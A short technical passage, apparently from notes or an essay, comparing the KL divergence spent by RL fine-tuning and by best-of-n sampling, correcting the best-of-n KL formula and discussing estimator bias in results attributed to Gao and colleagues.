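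The finding that RL uses more KL than best-of-n still holds after correcting the best-of-n formula. The formula can only overestimate KL, so using the true value widens the gap. If an RL run peaks at 20 nats, the formula puts the best-of-n peak at n = 400 in the first example at a quarter of that KL, while the true value of 2.8 nats is a seventh. The RL figure doesn't need a similar correction for the coin-like prompts, because an accurate estimate from sampled responses already includes their low KL.

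An RL estimate that is too high has the opposite effect. If the RL peak at 106 nats in the table came from k2 applied to whole responses, the true KL could be as low as 13.6 nats under the Gaussian approximation. That is about twice the 6.25 nats of the best-of-n peak, instead of 17 times. Gao and colleagues do not name their RL estimator, so the size of the gap in their plots is less certain than its direction.
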